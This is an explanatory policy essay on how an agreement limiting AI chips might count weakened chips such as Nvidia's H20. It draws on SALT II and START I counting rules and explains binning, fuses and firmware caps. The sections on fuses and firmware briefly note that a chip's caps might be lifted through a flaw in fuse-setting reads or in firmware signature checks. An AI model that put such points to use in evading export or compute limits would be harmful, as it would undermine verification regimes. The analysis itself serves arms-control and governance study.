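# Counting Every AI Chip of a Model at the Model's Maximum Capability

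## AI chips, the measures of their power, and the counting question

AI chips are processors for the arithmetic of machine learning. The number and strength of the chips that a country or company holds largely determine how large an AI model it can train and how many copies it can run. An agreement to restrain AI development might therefore limit chips. One difficulty is that many chips perform below the full capability of their design, because the maker weakened them for export, capped them in software or switched off faulty parts before selling them. Arms negotiators faced a similar problem with missiles. SALT II, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, counted every missile of a type tested with multiple warheads as a multiple-warhead missile, regardless of what each missile carried. To judge whether a limit on AI chips should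 treat weakened chips the same way, it helps to know what a chip's power consists of and how people measure it.

### What an accelerator does

AI chips are accelerators, processors that do one kind of arithmetic much faster than a general-purpose processor can. This arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. For computing purposes, an AI model is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Running the model means multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the products, billions of times for each word of output. Nvidia and AMD sell accelerators called graphics processing units (GPUs). Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), Amazon's Trainium chips and Huawei's Ascend chips do the same job.

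An accelerator's circuits sit on a die, a single piece of silicon. The maker mounts the die in a package, usually beside stacks of fast memory, and one die design can go into several products. The most important example here is Nvidia's H100 and H200, which each contain one die of the same design, the GH100, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H100 has five memory stacks around the die, and the H200 has six of a newer kind.

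How useful the package is depends mainly on its arithmetic rate, its memory bandwidth and the speed of its links to other chips.

The arithmetic rate is the number of operations per second. Halving the number of bits the chip uses to store each number roughly doubles the rate. Nvidia's specifications for the H200 list 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. Those figures assume "sparsity", which means the chip skips numbers that are zero. The rates without sparsity, called "dense" rates, are half as high.

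Memory bandwidth is the speed at which data moves between the memory and the die. It is 4.8 terabytes per second on the H200 and, according to Nvidia's H100 datasheet, 3.35 on the H100. A model with 70 billion weights of 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes. To produce one token, a word or piece of a word, an H100 has to read all 70 gigabytes, which takes about 21 milliseconds. The chip could do the arithmetic for that token, about 140 billion operations, in 0.07 milliseconds, so its arithmetic circuits are idle nearly all the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many requests in one pass, so that the chip reads the weights once for all of them.

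Training, by contrast, pushes large batches of text through the weights at once, so the chip does far more arithmetic each time it reads them. This is the reason for the rule of thumb in IFP's analysis that arithmetic usually limits training, while memory bandwidth usually limits inference, the running of a finished model. Nvidia's comparison of the H200 and H100, which have the same arithmetic rate, shows how much memory can matter. The company reports that the H200 has 1.9 times the H100's inference speed on Llama 2 70B, a model of about the size in the example. Part of that gain came from the H200's larger memory, which let Nvidia run 32 requests at a time, compared with 8 on the H100.

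The third quantity is interconnect, the speed of the links between chips. The largest models do not fit on one chip, and training them takes thousands of chips that exchange partial results throughout the run. If the links are slow, the chips sit idle. The H200 sends and receives up to 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink, Nvidia's own link, which is less than a fifth of its memory bandwidth. These limits interact. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, modelled the cost and speed of inference with separate constraints for arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and delay, and had to search over ways of dividing the work among chips to find the highest speed at a given cost.

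### Total processing performance

US export law condenses the arithmetic into a single figure called total processing performance, or TPP. The formula appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the office of the Commerce Department that runs export controls:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

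MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because datasheets by convention count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, so in practice 2 × MacTOPS is the dense rate on the datasheet. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the apparent gain from using shorter numbers. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts, and if it has several processing units, their scores add up.

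The H200's dense 16-bit rate is half of 1,979, or 989.5 trillion operations per second, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. Its dense 8-bit rate is half of 3,958, or 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 is also 15,832. The H100 has the same arithmetic rates, so it has the same score.

The H20 is a weaker version of these chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, to fall below US export thresholds. The usual figure for it is about 148 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. This figure is harder to verify, though it can be checked indirectly. A prospective buyer who asked on Nvidia's developer forum, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, had found no official datasheet and was only advised to contact the sales team. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire describes the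 H20 as a degraded H200 and says the H200 has "over six times" its processing power, which fits the ratio of 6.7 between the two scores. IFP puts the ratio a little lower, at "almost 6x", but the gap is large on either estimate.

TPP is based on a chip's theoretical peak rate, which the Bureau of Industry and Security takes to be the highest value the manufacturer claims in its published material. Real performance can be well below that. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about 80% of the H100's TPP, but McGuire reports that researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek found it delivered only 60% of the H100's performance in use.

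### H100-equivalents, and why the H20 has two values

TPP scores are hard to picture, so analysts often convert them into equivalent numbers of a familiar chip. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, uses H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit rate by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. Epoch chose the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

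The H20's dense 8-bit rate is about 296 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit rate. The H100's 8-bit rate is 1,979 trillion, so an H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents. TPP gives the same ratio (2,368 / 15,832). The two measures usually agree because peak rates tend to double whenever the bit length halves, but they differ on some newer chips. According to IFP, Nvidia's B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so its TPP is one and a half times as high at 4 bits, a difference that an H100-equivalent based on 8-bit arithmetic doesn't include.

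A much bigger difference appears when chips are measured by memory bandwidth. The H20's is usually given as 4.0 terabytes per second, which is more than the H100's.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | H100-equivalents by arithmetic | H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 0.15 | 1.19 |

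So the same H20 counts as about a seventh of an H100 or about 1.2 H100s, depending on the measure, and neither value is a mistake. In an earlier 2025 paper arguing against H20 exports, IFP described the chip as not particularly fast at training but 20% faster than the H100 at inference, a figure that almost exactly matches the ratio of the two chips' bandwidths.

That advantage has limits, though, and the 70-billion-weight model shows where they lie. An H20 reads the weights in 17.5 milliseconds against the H100's 21, so with a single request it wins. Each extra request in the same pass adds about half a millisecond of arithmetic on the H20, and at roughly 44 simultaneous requests the arithmetic alone takes as long as the H100's whole pass. Beyond that the H20 is the slower chip. (This is a crude calculation. It assumes that the chip reads and calculates at the same time, and it ignores the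 memory that each request needs for its own text, which would move the crossover in the H20's favour.)

No fixed weighting of arithmetic and memory will suit every use, because the ratio of arithmetic to memory bandwidth varies substantially across the tasks of AI agents, from chatbots to programs that operate a computer (*Heterogeneous Computing*, 2026). The choice of measure also affects estimates of how fast total capacity is growing. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page listed a new index that counts memory and links between chips as well as arithmetic. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI still regards operations per second as the single most useful metric, though an imperfect proxy, and arithmetic remains the usual measure for comparing stocks of chips.

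### Why a cap needs a conversion rule

If an agreement capped only the number of AI chips that each country or large company may hold, it would not reliably limit their computing power, because some chips are much more powerful than others. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), one of Amazon's Trainium2 chips has the computing power of about two thirds of an H100, and a TPUv7 has that of 2.3 H100s. A company that replaced each Trainium2 with a TPUv7 would more than triple its computing power without adding a chip. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but that their total computing power doubled because the mix shifted to stronger chips. A workable cap therefore has to limit total computing power, calculated by multiplying the number of each kind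 of chip by a value for its power and adding the results. US regulators already use a similar total. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), one route to a licence for selling certain chips to China requires their aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to be no more than 50% of the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to US customers.

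The hard part of adding up chips' capability is deciding what value to give a chip when products of the same family differ. When Epoch AI estimates the total memory bandwidth of all AI chips sold, some chips come in variants with different bandwidths. It uses the figure for the most popular variant, or an average if it cannot tell which one dominated. That is reasonable for a research estimate, but if a government were bound by a cap, both it and its rivals would have much more reason to argue about the choice.

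### The question

Limited chips come in three kinds, and the way the maker imposes the limit affects whether anyone can undo it.

- An export variant shares its die design with a stronger product, but the maker sells it with lower capability so that it meets another country's rules.
- A firmware-capped card has intact circuits that the chip's low-level software holds below their full rate.
- A binned part is a chip that the maker sells at a lower grade, with some circuits switched off, because those circuits are faulty or slow.

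The H20 is an export variant, and a country could realistically hold a large stock of them. IFP estimated in 2025 that China already had roughly a million, with about 1.3 million more on order. The counting question is whether a million H20s count as 150,000 H100-equivalents or as a million.

The first answer comes from an as-sold count, which credits each chip with the capability it had when it left the maker. The second comes from a type rule, which gives every unit of a type the same capability, the attributed maximum, regardless of what an individual unit can do. Here the attributed maximum would be the arithmetic rate of the H100 and H200. The two answers differ by 850,000 H100-equivalents, which is a lot for a country in China's position. You et al. put Huawei's entire 2025 output of Ascend chips at about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The million H20s would be worth less than a third of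 that output under the as-sold count and nearly twice as much as that output under the type rule. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, of which the H20s would be about 1% under the as-sold count or somewhat under 7% under the type rule.

The dispute is this large only because the agreement in the example counts arithmetic performance, which Nvidia cut in the H20. If the agreement capped memory bandwidth instead, a million H20s would count as 1.19 million H100-equivalents as sold and 1.43 million at the H200's bandwidth, so the choice of rule would matter far less.

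## The SALT II rule that counted every missile of a tested type as multiple-warhead

The type rule, under which a million H20s count as a million H100s, has its clearest precedent in nuclear arms control. During the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union were putting several warheads on missiles that had carried one. Each warhead had its own heat-resistant shell for reentering the atmosphere, and the missile could send the shells to separate targets. These shells are called multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs. The two governments wanted to limit missiles with MIRVs, but neither could see inside the other's silos, so they agreed to count by type.

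Talks on SALT II began in November 1972. Two years later, at Vladivostok, President Ford and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed that each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, of which 1,320 could have MIRVs. President Carter and Brezhnev signed the treaty in Vienna in June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. According to the US government's history of the negotiations, which opens the Aerospace Corporation's copy of the treaty (2021), Carter asked the Senate to delay its debate in January 1980 because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments then promised to observe the treaty, including its counting rules, for as long as the other did. This lasted until May 1986, when President Reagan, alleging Soviet violations, declared that the treaty would no longer set the standard for American forces.

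### What the treaty limited

SALT II limited launchers, meaning silos on land and launch tubes in submarines. Satellites can count silos, but a spare missile can be hidden in a warehouse. The Congressional Research Service (1982) warned that if a treaty limited only missiles, a country could give up missiles, keep their launchers and, without inspections, secretly put other missiles into the old silos.

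The limits in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* are nested. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 kilometres.

| What the limit covered | Maximum for each side |
|---|---|
| All long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 in 1981 |
| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, plus bombers with long-range cruise missiles | 1,320 |
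| Launchers of MIRVed missiles, on land and at sea | 1,200 |
| Launchers of MIRVed ICBMs | 820 |

(Ballistic missiles launched from aircraft also came under the first three limits, but neither side had any.)

### How one test counted for a whole type

The rule is in Article II, paragraph 5, and in the "agreed statements" and "common understandings" that Carter and Brezhnev signed with the treaty. It works in four steps (Federation of American Scientists' text of the treaty, 1979).

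1. A party flight-tests a missile with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles. Every missile of that type then counts as MIRVed, even if the party also tests the type with a single warhead.
2. If a launcher contains or fires a MIRVed missile, it counts as a launcher developed and tested for such missiles.
3. Every other launcher of the same type then counts the same way, whatever it contains.
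4. All these launchers go into the Article V totals, the lower three rows of the table, except those that a party uses only for testing or training.

The treaty named seven missile types that had already met the first condition. The American ones were the Minuteman III on land and the Poseidon C-3 and Trident C-4 at sea. The Soviet ones were the RSM-50 at sea and the RS-16, RS-18 and RS-20 on land, which Western officials called the SS-17, SS-19 and SS-18 respectively.

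The rule assigned each launcher to a category without estimating how many warheads its missile carried, so a launcher counted once toward the 820 limit whether its missile had three warheads or ten. Article IV separately barred each side from putting more reentry vehicles on an existing type of ICBM than it had already tested on that type. The maximum was ten for the RS-20, six for the RS-18 and four for the RS-16. It was seven for the Minuteman III, although the United States had never deployed that missile with more than three and promised not to.

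The exemption for test and training launchers could have become a loophole, so the parties restricted it. Neither side could increase its number of these launchers by 15 percent or more, or turn them into ordinary ICBM launchers.

A party could remove a launcher from the MIRVed total only by dismantling, destroying or converting it, under procedures that both sides would settle in a joint commission. Loading it with a single-warhead missile was not enough. After the treaty took effect, any launcher that a party built or substantially rebuilt for missiles without MIRVs would have to look different from the outside than launchers for MIRVed missiles.

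### Why the parties counted types

The treaty gave neither side a right to inspect the other's silos, so each relied on "national technical means", meaning its own satellites and other remote sensors. Each side could learn a good deal about a type of missile this way because test flights are hard to hide. During a test, the missile transmits telemetry, radio data about its performance, which the other side can intercept. The treaty banned encrypting this data whenever encryption would impede verification.

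A missile in a silo gives no such evidence. A satellite can photograph the silo and show what type it is, but the warheads are underground beneath a closed door. In the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefings on SALT Negotiations* (1978), Secretary of State Cyrus Vance listed the number of reentry vehicles among the difficulties of verification. A report in the same volume by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the US agency that handled such treaties, divides monitoring into three tasks, none of which requires looking inside a silo: counting launchers and bombers, measuring quantities such as a missile's payload, and watching for banned activity.

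The agency's report also argued that detection doesn't need to be certain to deter cheating. American analysts would call a slightly less than 50 percent chance of detection low confidence, but a Soviet planner would probably see it as a high risk. This argument is reasonable for violations that leave traces, such as building extra silos, but much weaker for the contents of a silo, where cheating might leave nothing to photograph.

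Carter and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, discussed the rule at the White House on 23 September 1977. According to the Soviet record, *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (University of Maryland Digital Archive, 1977), Gromyko said that if a missile had been "tested even once with MIRV", all missiles of its type would count as multiple-warhead, and he presented this as a concession to the Americans. Carter replied that it was not a one-sided concession, because without the rule the parties would have to check every missile.

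But the rule applied only after a missile type had been tested with multiple warheads, so a party could avoid the count by avoiding that test. Carter raised this problem at a second meeting later that month. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the American record of that meeting, records him pointing out that a country could test a new missile and install existing MIRVs on it afterwards. Gromyko was surprised to hear an American president doubt that the United States could distinguish tests with multiple warheads from tests without them, and asked since when it had been "a technically underdeveloped country".

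The final treaty narrowed the gap. It allowed each side only one new type of ICBM, which limited the opportunities to hide a capability in a new missile. If a missile tested after 1 May 1979 performed the maneuvers for aiming and releasing a reentry vehicle, that counted towards its permitted maximum even if it released nothing. If an existing type of ICBM had one warhead and a device for aiming it, the warhead had to weigh at least half as much as the missile's payload, which left little room to add more warheads later.

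### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

One dispute about the rule concerned two Soviet missile fields in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. Fred Iklé described the problem to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in September 1976, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)*. The fields had 180 launchers, all of the type the Americans associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. American intelligence indicated that some contained SS-19s and others SS-11s, an older missile without MIRVs, but it had "no hard evidence on the mix".

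Soviet negotiators in Geneva had just offered to count all their SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers as MIRVed, with these two fields as a special case. They said that more of the 180 launchers there held missiles without MIRVs than with them. Iklé noted that Soviet leaders had earlier been willing to count any missile tested with MIRVs, but this was the first time their Geneva delegation had accepted the American position on launchers. The overcount comes from counting launchers, because the SS-11s at the two fields, which everyone agreed were non-MIRVed missiles, would count as MIRVed only because of the silos they were in.

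A year later the Soviet Union gave up the special case. Gromyko told Carter that the issue was "artificially contrived", since MIRVed launchers had distinctive features that American satellites could observe. But he agreed to count all the launchers in both areas under the 820 limit, a decision he called painful. In return he expected Carter to keep to an earlier statement that the treaty would set no separate limit on putting MIRVs on the largest Soviet missiles. A common understanding in the final treaty names both areas and counts every ICBM launcher there, so the parties never had to agree on whether a satellite could tell the launchers apart.

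The size of the overcount depends on how many of the 180 launchers held SS-11s. The Soviet Union stated in 1976 that more than half did. If that was true, the number was at least 91. It was at most 179, because at least one launcher held an SS-19. At the limit of 820, between 11 and 22 percent of the missiles counted as MIRVed ICBMs would therefore have had no MIRVs. With 91 SS-11s, the Soviet Union would have had 729 MIRVed ICBMs, counted as 820 under the treaty.

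These figures are based on statements by Soviet negotiators, who had an interest in a high number of SS-11s. American intelligence confirmed only that there were some SS-11s. The mix, and the rule's effect on the Soviet Union, could also have changed by 1979. In the data that the American Presidency Project reproduces, the Soviet Union declared 608 launchers of MIRVed ICBMs on the day it signed, a figure that should include all 180. It could therefore add 212 more before reaching the limit, and the overcount would not have constrained it until then.

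Undercounting could have produced a larger error in warheads. Suppose the treaty had accepted the Soviet statement and counted 91 of the launchers as non-MIRVed, and the Soviet Union had then replaced their SS-11s with SS-19s without the Americans noticing. Assuming one warhead per SS-11 and the tested maximum of six per SS-19, those launchers would have gone from 91 warheads to 546, while the treaty count stayed the same. The type rule removed that opportunity but overcounted 91 launchers.

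The rule also removed a reason to leave SS-11s in launchers that counted as MIRVed. Such a launcher took up one place under the 820 limit whichever missile it held, so replacing an SS-11 with an SS-19 would add five warheads without using another place. The Soviet Union might have made the replacement anyway for military reasons.

### Exceptions for differences that satellites could see

The treaty also applied type rules to cruise missiles and bombers, but in those cases it allowed exceptions for weaker versions that the other side could recognise.

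SALT II counted every cruise missile of a type as long-range if any missile of that type could fly more than 600 kilometres. A flight test beyond that distance was sufficient proof. But range meant how far the missile could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, so a missile capable of more than 600 kilometres counted as long-range even if it was only tested over shorter distances. A shorter-range version was exempt if it had externally observable design features that distinguished it from the long-range version.

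The bomber rule was similar. Every bomber of a heavy type, such as the American B-52 or the Soviet Tupolev-95, counted as a heavy bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences", meaning visible differences which indicate that it cannot perform a heavy bomber's mission. Missing bomb-bay doors would plausibly qualify, but a different paint scheme would not, because it doesn't affect what the aircraft can do. The parties had to be able to verify the differences by satellite and other national means, and each could take cooperative steps to make them easier to see.

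The treaty applied this test to 31 Soviet Myasishchev aircraft of a heavy-bomber type that served as tankers, refuelling other planes in flight. The Soviet Union agreed to give them functionally related observable differences within six months of the treaty taking effect. It would have to modify the aircraft, rather than just declare them tankers, before they could be treated as something other than bombers.

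The parties exempted the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting relative of the Tupolev-95, from the test of observable differences. They agreed that in its current configuration it was a different type from the heavy bombers, and that this set no precedent for other aircraft. The exemption shows that whether two closely related airframes counted as one type or two under the treaty was partly a matter of negotiation.

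Sometimes the parties had no visible difference to rely on. The Soviet SS-16, an ICBM, appeared to share several components with the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that SALT II did not limit. According to the government history in the Aerospace Corporation's copy, it would have been very difficult to tell deployments of the two apart. The parties banned the SS-16 altogether instead of counting every SS-20 as an ICBM. This worked for a missile the Soviet Union was prepared to give up, but a ban on a weapon central to its forces would have been much harder to agree on.

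### START I and the attributed number of warheads

START I, which the two countries signed in July 1991, replaced SALT II's yes-or-no category with a number because its main limits included 6,000 warheads for each side. The treaty attributed a number of warheads to each missile type and counted every deployed missile of that type as carrying that many, even if it actually carried fewer. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, which the Federation of American Scientists republished, explains that a "warhead" in the treaty is a unit of account and not a physical object.

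For missile types that already existed, the two governments recorded the numbers in an agreed database. For new types, the starting point was the maximum number of reentry vehicles the party had flight-tested on that type. As in SALT II, carrying out the release procedure counted as releasing a vehicle, even if none was released.

A party might still test a large new missile with few warheads and add others later. START I therefore set a minimum based on throw-weight, which is essentially the weight of everything a missile can send towards its targets, including the reentry vehicles and the mechanism that releases them. In Equipo Nizkor's copy of the START I treaty, the minimum is the nearest whole number below this result:

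0.4 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on the type

An imaginary new missile has a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms. Its owner has tested it with at most three reentry vehicles, the lightest of which weighs 300 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 1,600 kilograms, and 1,600 ÷ 300 = 5.33, so the minimum is five, and every missile of this type counts as having five warheads. The minimum matters only when it is higher than the tested maximum, so if the owner had tested the missile with seven, each one would count as having seven.

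The result depends on the weight of the lightest vehicle. At 150 kilograms the minimum would be ten, and at 1,000 kilograms it would be one. A missile that can lift a heavy load and has flown with a light warhead could plausibly carry many of them, so its owner had to accept a high count. The 40 percent rule applied to new types with one reentry vehicle and to those with several on a front section of an existing design. For a fundamentally new design, the parties would have to agree on whether the rule applied, and until they did, the count would be the tested maximum. Each side could have no more than two such types.

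#### Lowering the number

SALT II gave a party no credit for putting fewer warheads on a MIRVed missile. START I gave credit for this, but only for existing missile types. Subject to several conditions, a party could lower the number of warheads attributed to its missiles by up to 1,250 in total at any one time. For types other than the Minuteman III, the limits were 500 of those warheads in total and four per missile.

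ICBMs of one type with different attributed warhead numbers could not share a base. A similar rule separated submarine missiles by ocean. If a party lowered the number by more than two, it had to destroy each missile's reentry vehicle platform and install a new one. For the Minuteman III, any reduction required this. Once a party had lowered the number on an ICBM other than the Minuteman III, it could not give any new type of ICBM a higher number than the lowest one it had claimed.

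These conditions served the same purpose as the visible differences between SALT II's bombers. Because each type had only one warhead number at each base, a missile's location showed which count applied. Destroying the platform made it slower and more expensive to put the warheads back. START I also had a long protocol on inspections, so the parties no longer relied on satellites alone. The treaty still limited the use of the lower count, and the 1,250 warheads were only about a fifth of the 6,000 it allowed each side.

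#### Bombers counted below their capability

Attribution could also undercount warheads. Under START I, each of the first 150 American bombers with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads. SALT II had set a maximum of twenty such missiles for a B-52, so 150 fully loaded bombers could have carried 3,000 cruise missiles and counted as 1,500 warheads. Each bomber beyond the first 150 counted as the number of cruise missiles it was actually equipped to carry. For the Soviet Union, the first 180 bombers counted as eight warheads each. A bomber with other nuclear weapons, such as bombs, counted as one warhead regardless of its load.

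In its analysis, the government acknowledged that these rules "discounted" bomber weapons and that the real number would almost certainly be higher than the attributed one. The attributed number was therefore a negotiated value, which could be the most a weapon had been shown to carry, an estimate of what it might carry, or a deliberately low figure.

### Japan's Mogami-class cruisers

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 shows what can happen when governments count a weapon as it was built. It limited the total tonnage of each major navy's cruisers, counting those with guns above 155 millimetres as heavy and the rest as light. Japan had nearly used up its heavy cruiser allowance, but according to Navypedia, an online encyclopedia of warships, it could still build 50,955 tons of light cruisers by the end of 1936.

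The navy planned six ships to fill that allowance almost exactly, four of 8,500 tons and two of 8,450. The first four became the Mogami class, with fifteen 155-millimetre guns each, the largest calibre a light cruiser could carry. Their designers worked from plans for a heavy cruiser that Japan had abandoned because of the treaty. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, Japan rebuilt the ships in 1939 and 1940 and replaced the 155-millimetre guns with 20-centimetre ones, which made the four ships heavy cruisers. The old guns went to the Yamato-class battleships, another cruiser and coastal batteries.

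The change did not break the treaty, whose limits had expired at the end of 1936. It also required rebuilding the ships in a shipyard, which is far slower and easier to notice than changing the warheads on a missile. But the ships' original guns had been a poor indication of what the hulls could carry.

A rule like SALT II's would not have caught this in advance either. No Mogami-class ship had 20-centimetre guns before the reconstruction, so the whole class would have counted as light until the first ship was refitted, and as heavy from then on. To count the ships as heavy from the start, the treaty would have needed a rule closer to START I's throw-weight minimum, which depended on what a design could carry as well as on what its owner had tested.

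## How chips of one design come to differ, and which maximum would be attributed

The Mogami-class ships counted as light cruisers because of their guns, although their hulls could carry heavier ones. Chips raise a similar problem because two chips with the same die design can have very different arithmetic rates. A type rule would attribute the same maximum to both, but negotiators would first have to decide whether to base it on the design, the best product on sale or a test. The choice depends partly on why the weaker chip is weaker, since the capability it lacks may still be on the die or may never have been there.

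Nvidia's Hopper family shows most of the ways chips of one design can differ. The GH100 die consists largely of repeated blocks called streaming multiprocessors (SMs). Each SM has four Tensor Cores, the circuits that do the multiply-accumulate operations for AI. According to Nvidia (2022), the full design has 144 SMs, 60 megabytes of shared cache (fast memory on the die) and connections for six memory stacks beside the die.

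A chip works in steps called clock cycles. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from Nvidia, calculate its peak arithmetic rate like this:

peak rate = active SMs × operations per SM per cycle × cycles per second

For the H100 this is 132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion, or 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. With all 144 SMs active at the same clock speed, the result would be 1,079 trillion.

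| | Active SMs | Dense 16-bit rate (trillion per second) | Memory stacks | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | NVLink (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full GH100 design | 144 | 1,079 (calculated) | 6 | depends on the memory | 900 |
| H200 | 132 | 989 | 6 | 4.8 | 900 |
| H100 SXM | 132 | 989 | 5 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H100 PCIe | 114 | 756 | 5 | 2.0 | 600 |
| H20 | 78 (from a benchmark) | 148 | 6 | 4.0 | 900 |

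The SXM version of the H100, a module for dense servers, defines an H100-equivalent. The PCIe version is a card for standard server slots and draws about half as much power. No product in the table has all 144 SMs active.

### Faulty circuits switched off after testing

Chip factories print dies on silicon wafers, and small flaws ruin some of the circuits. Larger dies are more likely to contain a flaw, and the GH100 is about as large as dies get. Its area is 814 square millimetres. A chipmaking machine can print at most 858 square millimetres in one exposure, according to Zhang, who analysed the H20 for Tencent Technology shortly before its release.

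In a simple model where flaws land at random, the share of dies with no flaw is e^(−n), where n is the average number of flaws per die. At an assumed but plausible density of 0.1 flaws per square centimetre, n is 0.81 and 44% of the dies are perfect. A company that could sell only perfect dies would throw away more than half of the dies it made.

Makers avoid this waste by binning. They test each die, switch off the SMs that fail and sell the die as a product that needs fewer of them. The H100 SXM needs 132 of the die's 144 SMs. According to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from a company that rents out chips, dies that cannot run 132 SMs reliably can still become the PCIe version, which needs 114. The guide is a weak source for Nvidia's practice, but it fits Nvidia's own description, in which the SMs come in eight large groups and the PCIe version has "7 or 8" of them. Two cards with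 the same name can therefore have different parts of the die switched off, as one would expect if Nvidia is working around faults.

A faulty SM has no usable capability, and repairing it in a finished chip is impractical. But binned parts usually also have sound circuits switched off. The average die in the model has less than one flaw, yet every H100 SXM has 12 inactive SMs. Buyers expect identical products, so Nvidia has to switch off working SMs on its better dies. Some of these may be too slow or too power-hungry to run at the rated speed. Nvidia doesn't publish how many of the inactive SMs are sound, and outsiders can't tell for any particular card.

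### Working circuits disabled by fuses

The factory switches a circuit off permanently with fuses, which are tiny conducting links on the die that it can blow with a pulse of current or cut with a laser during testing. Fuses are the usual way to disable faulty circuits, but a maker can also use them to disable working ones and create a weaker product. The capability then still exists in the silicon, but there is no normal way to use it.

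How hard it is to restore a circuit disabled by a fuse depends on what the fuse does, which the datasheet doesn't show. If the fuse breaks the circuit's own connection, someone would have to open the package and rebuild microscopic wiring under several layers of metal, one chip at a time. This would probably cost more than buying a better chip, and many chips would not survive it. But a fuse may only record a setting that other circuits or the firmware read when the chip starts, and a flaw in how the chip reads that setting might let someone get around it without touching the silicon.

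### Caps in firmware and drivers

A firmware cap leaves the circuits intact and connected, so a change of software is enough to restore all of the missing capability. The firmware controls how fast the clock runs, how much power the chip may draw and which functions are available. The driver, the program through which an operating system uses the chip, can impose limits too. The main obstacle to removing a cap is usually that the chip accepts only firmware digitally signed by its maker, so anyone else needs the maker's signing key or a flaw in the signature check.

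Owners can also slow their chips by limiting their power in software. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) compares H100s and H200s under such limits. At the same limit, the H100 was slightly faster than the H200 at heavy arithmetic, because the H200's memory took more of the available power. An H200 limited to 200 watts still drew about 250 when it used its memory heavily.

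The H100 NVL, another version of the H100, has a lower peak than the SXM version solely because its clock is slower. Both have 132 active SMs, but *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) puts the NVL's peak at 835 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the SXM version. By the formula, the NVL's clock runs at about 1.54 billion cycles per second instead of 1.83 billion. All the circuits needed for the higher rate are active, but new firmware alone might not be enough to reach it, because the card would also need more power and cooling.

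A product is often weaker for more than one reason. The H100 PCIe performs 233 trillion fewer operations per second than the SXM version. Having 18 fewer SMs accounts for about 135 trillion of the difference, and a slower clock accounts for the other 98 trillion.

### Weaker memory or links in the package

On Hopper products, the die and the memory stacks sit on a shared base that contains the wiring between them. The 80-gigabyte H100 has five stacks, although the die can connect to six. *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), which describes a German research machine, lists a 94-gigabyte H100 SXM with all six. Those six stacks use an older kind of memory and supply 2.4 terabytes per second, less than the 3.35 terabytes per second that the five stacks on the 80-gigabyte H100 usually supply.

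If a package has less memory or slower memory, the unit doesn't contain the missing capability. Adding it to a Hopper chip would require separating the die from its base and building a new package, which takes a specialised factory. On graphics cards for gaming and workstations, the memory chips are soldered to the circuit board around the package, so replacing them is much easier, though it still takes skill.

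A die can have complete circuits for a fast link while the package leaves some of them unconnected. Zhang points out that a maker can cut links and memory connections more cheaply in the base than on the die, because the base's wiring is coarser. Arithmetic has to be cut on the die, where the SMs are.

### Nvidia's export variants

Nvidia's first export variant, the A800, appeared in 2022, just after the US government restricted exports of chips that combined high arithmetic rates with fast links. This chip was a version of the A100, Nvidia's main AI chip before the H100, with slower links. The A800 transferred 400 gigabytes per second, compared with the A100's 600, according to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune.

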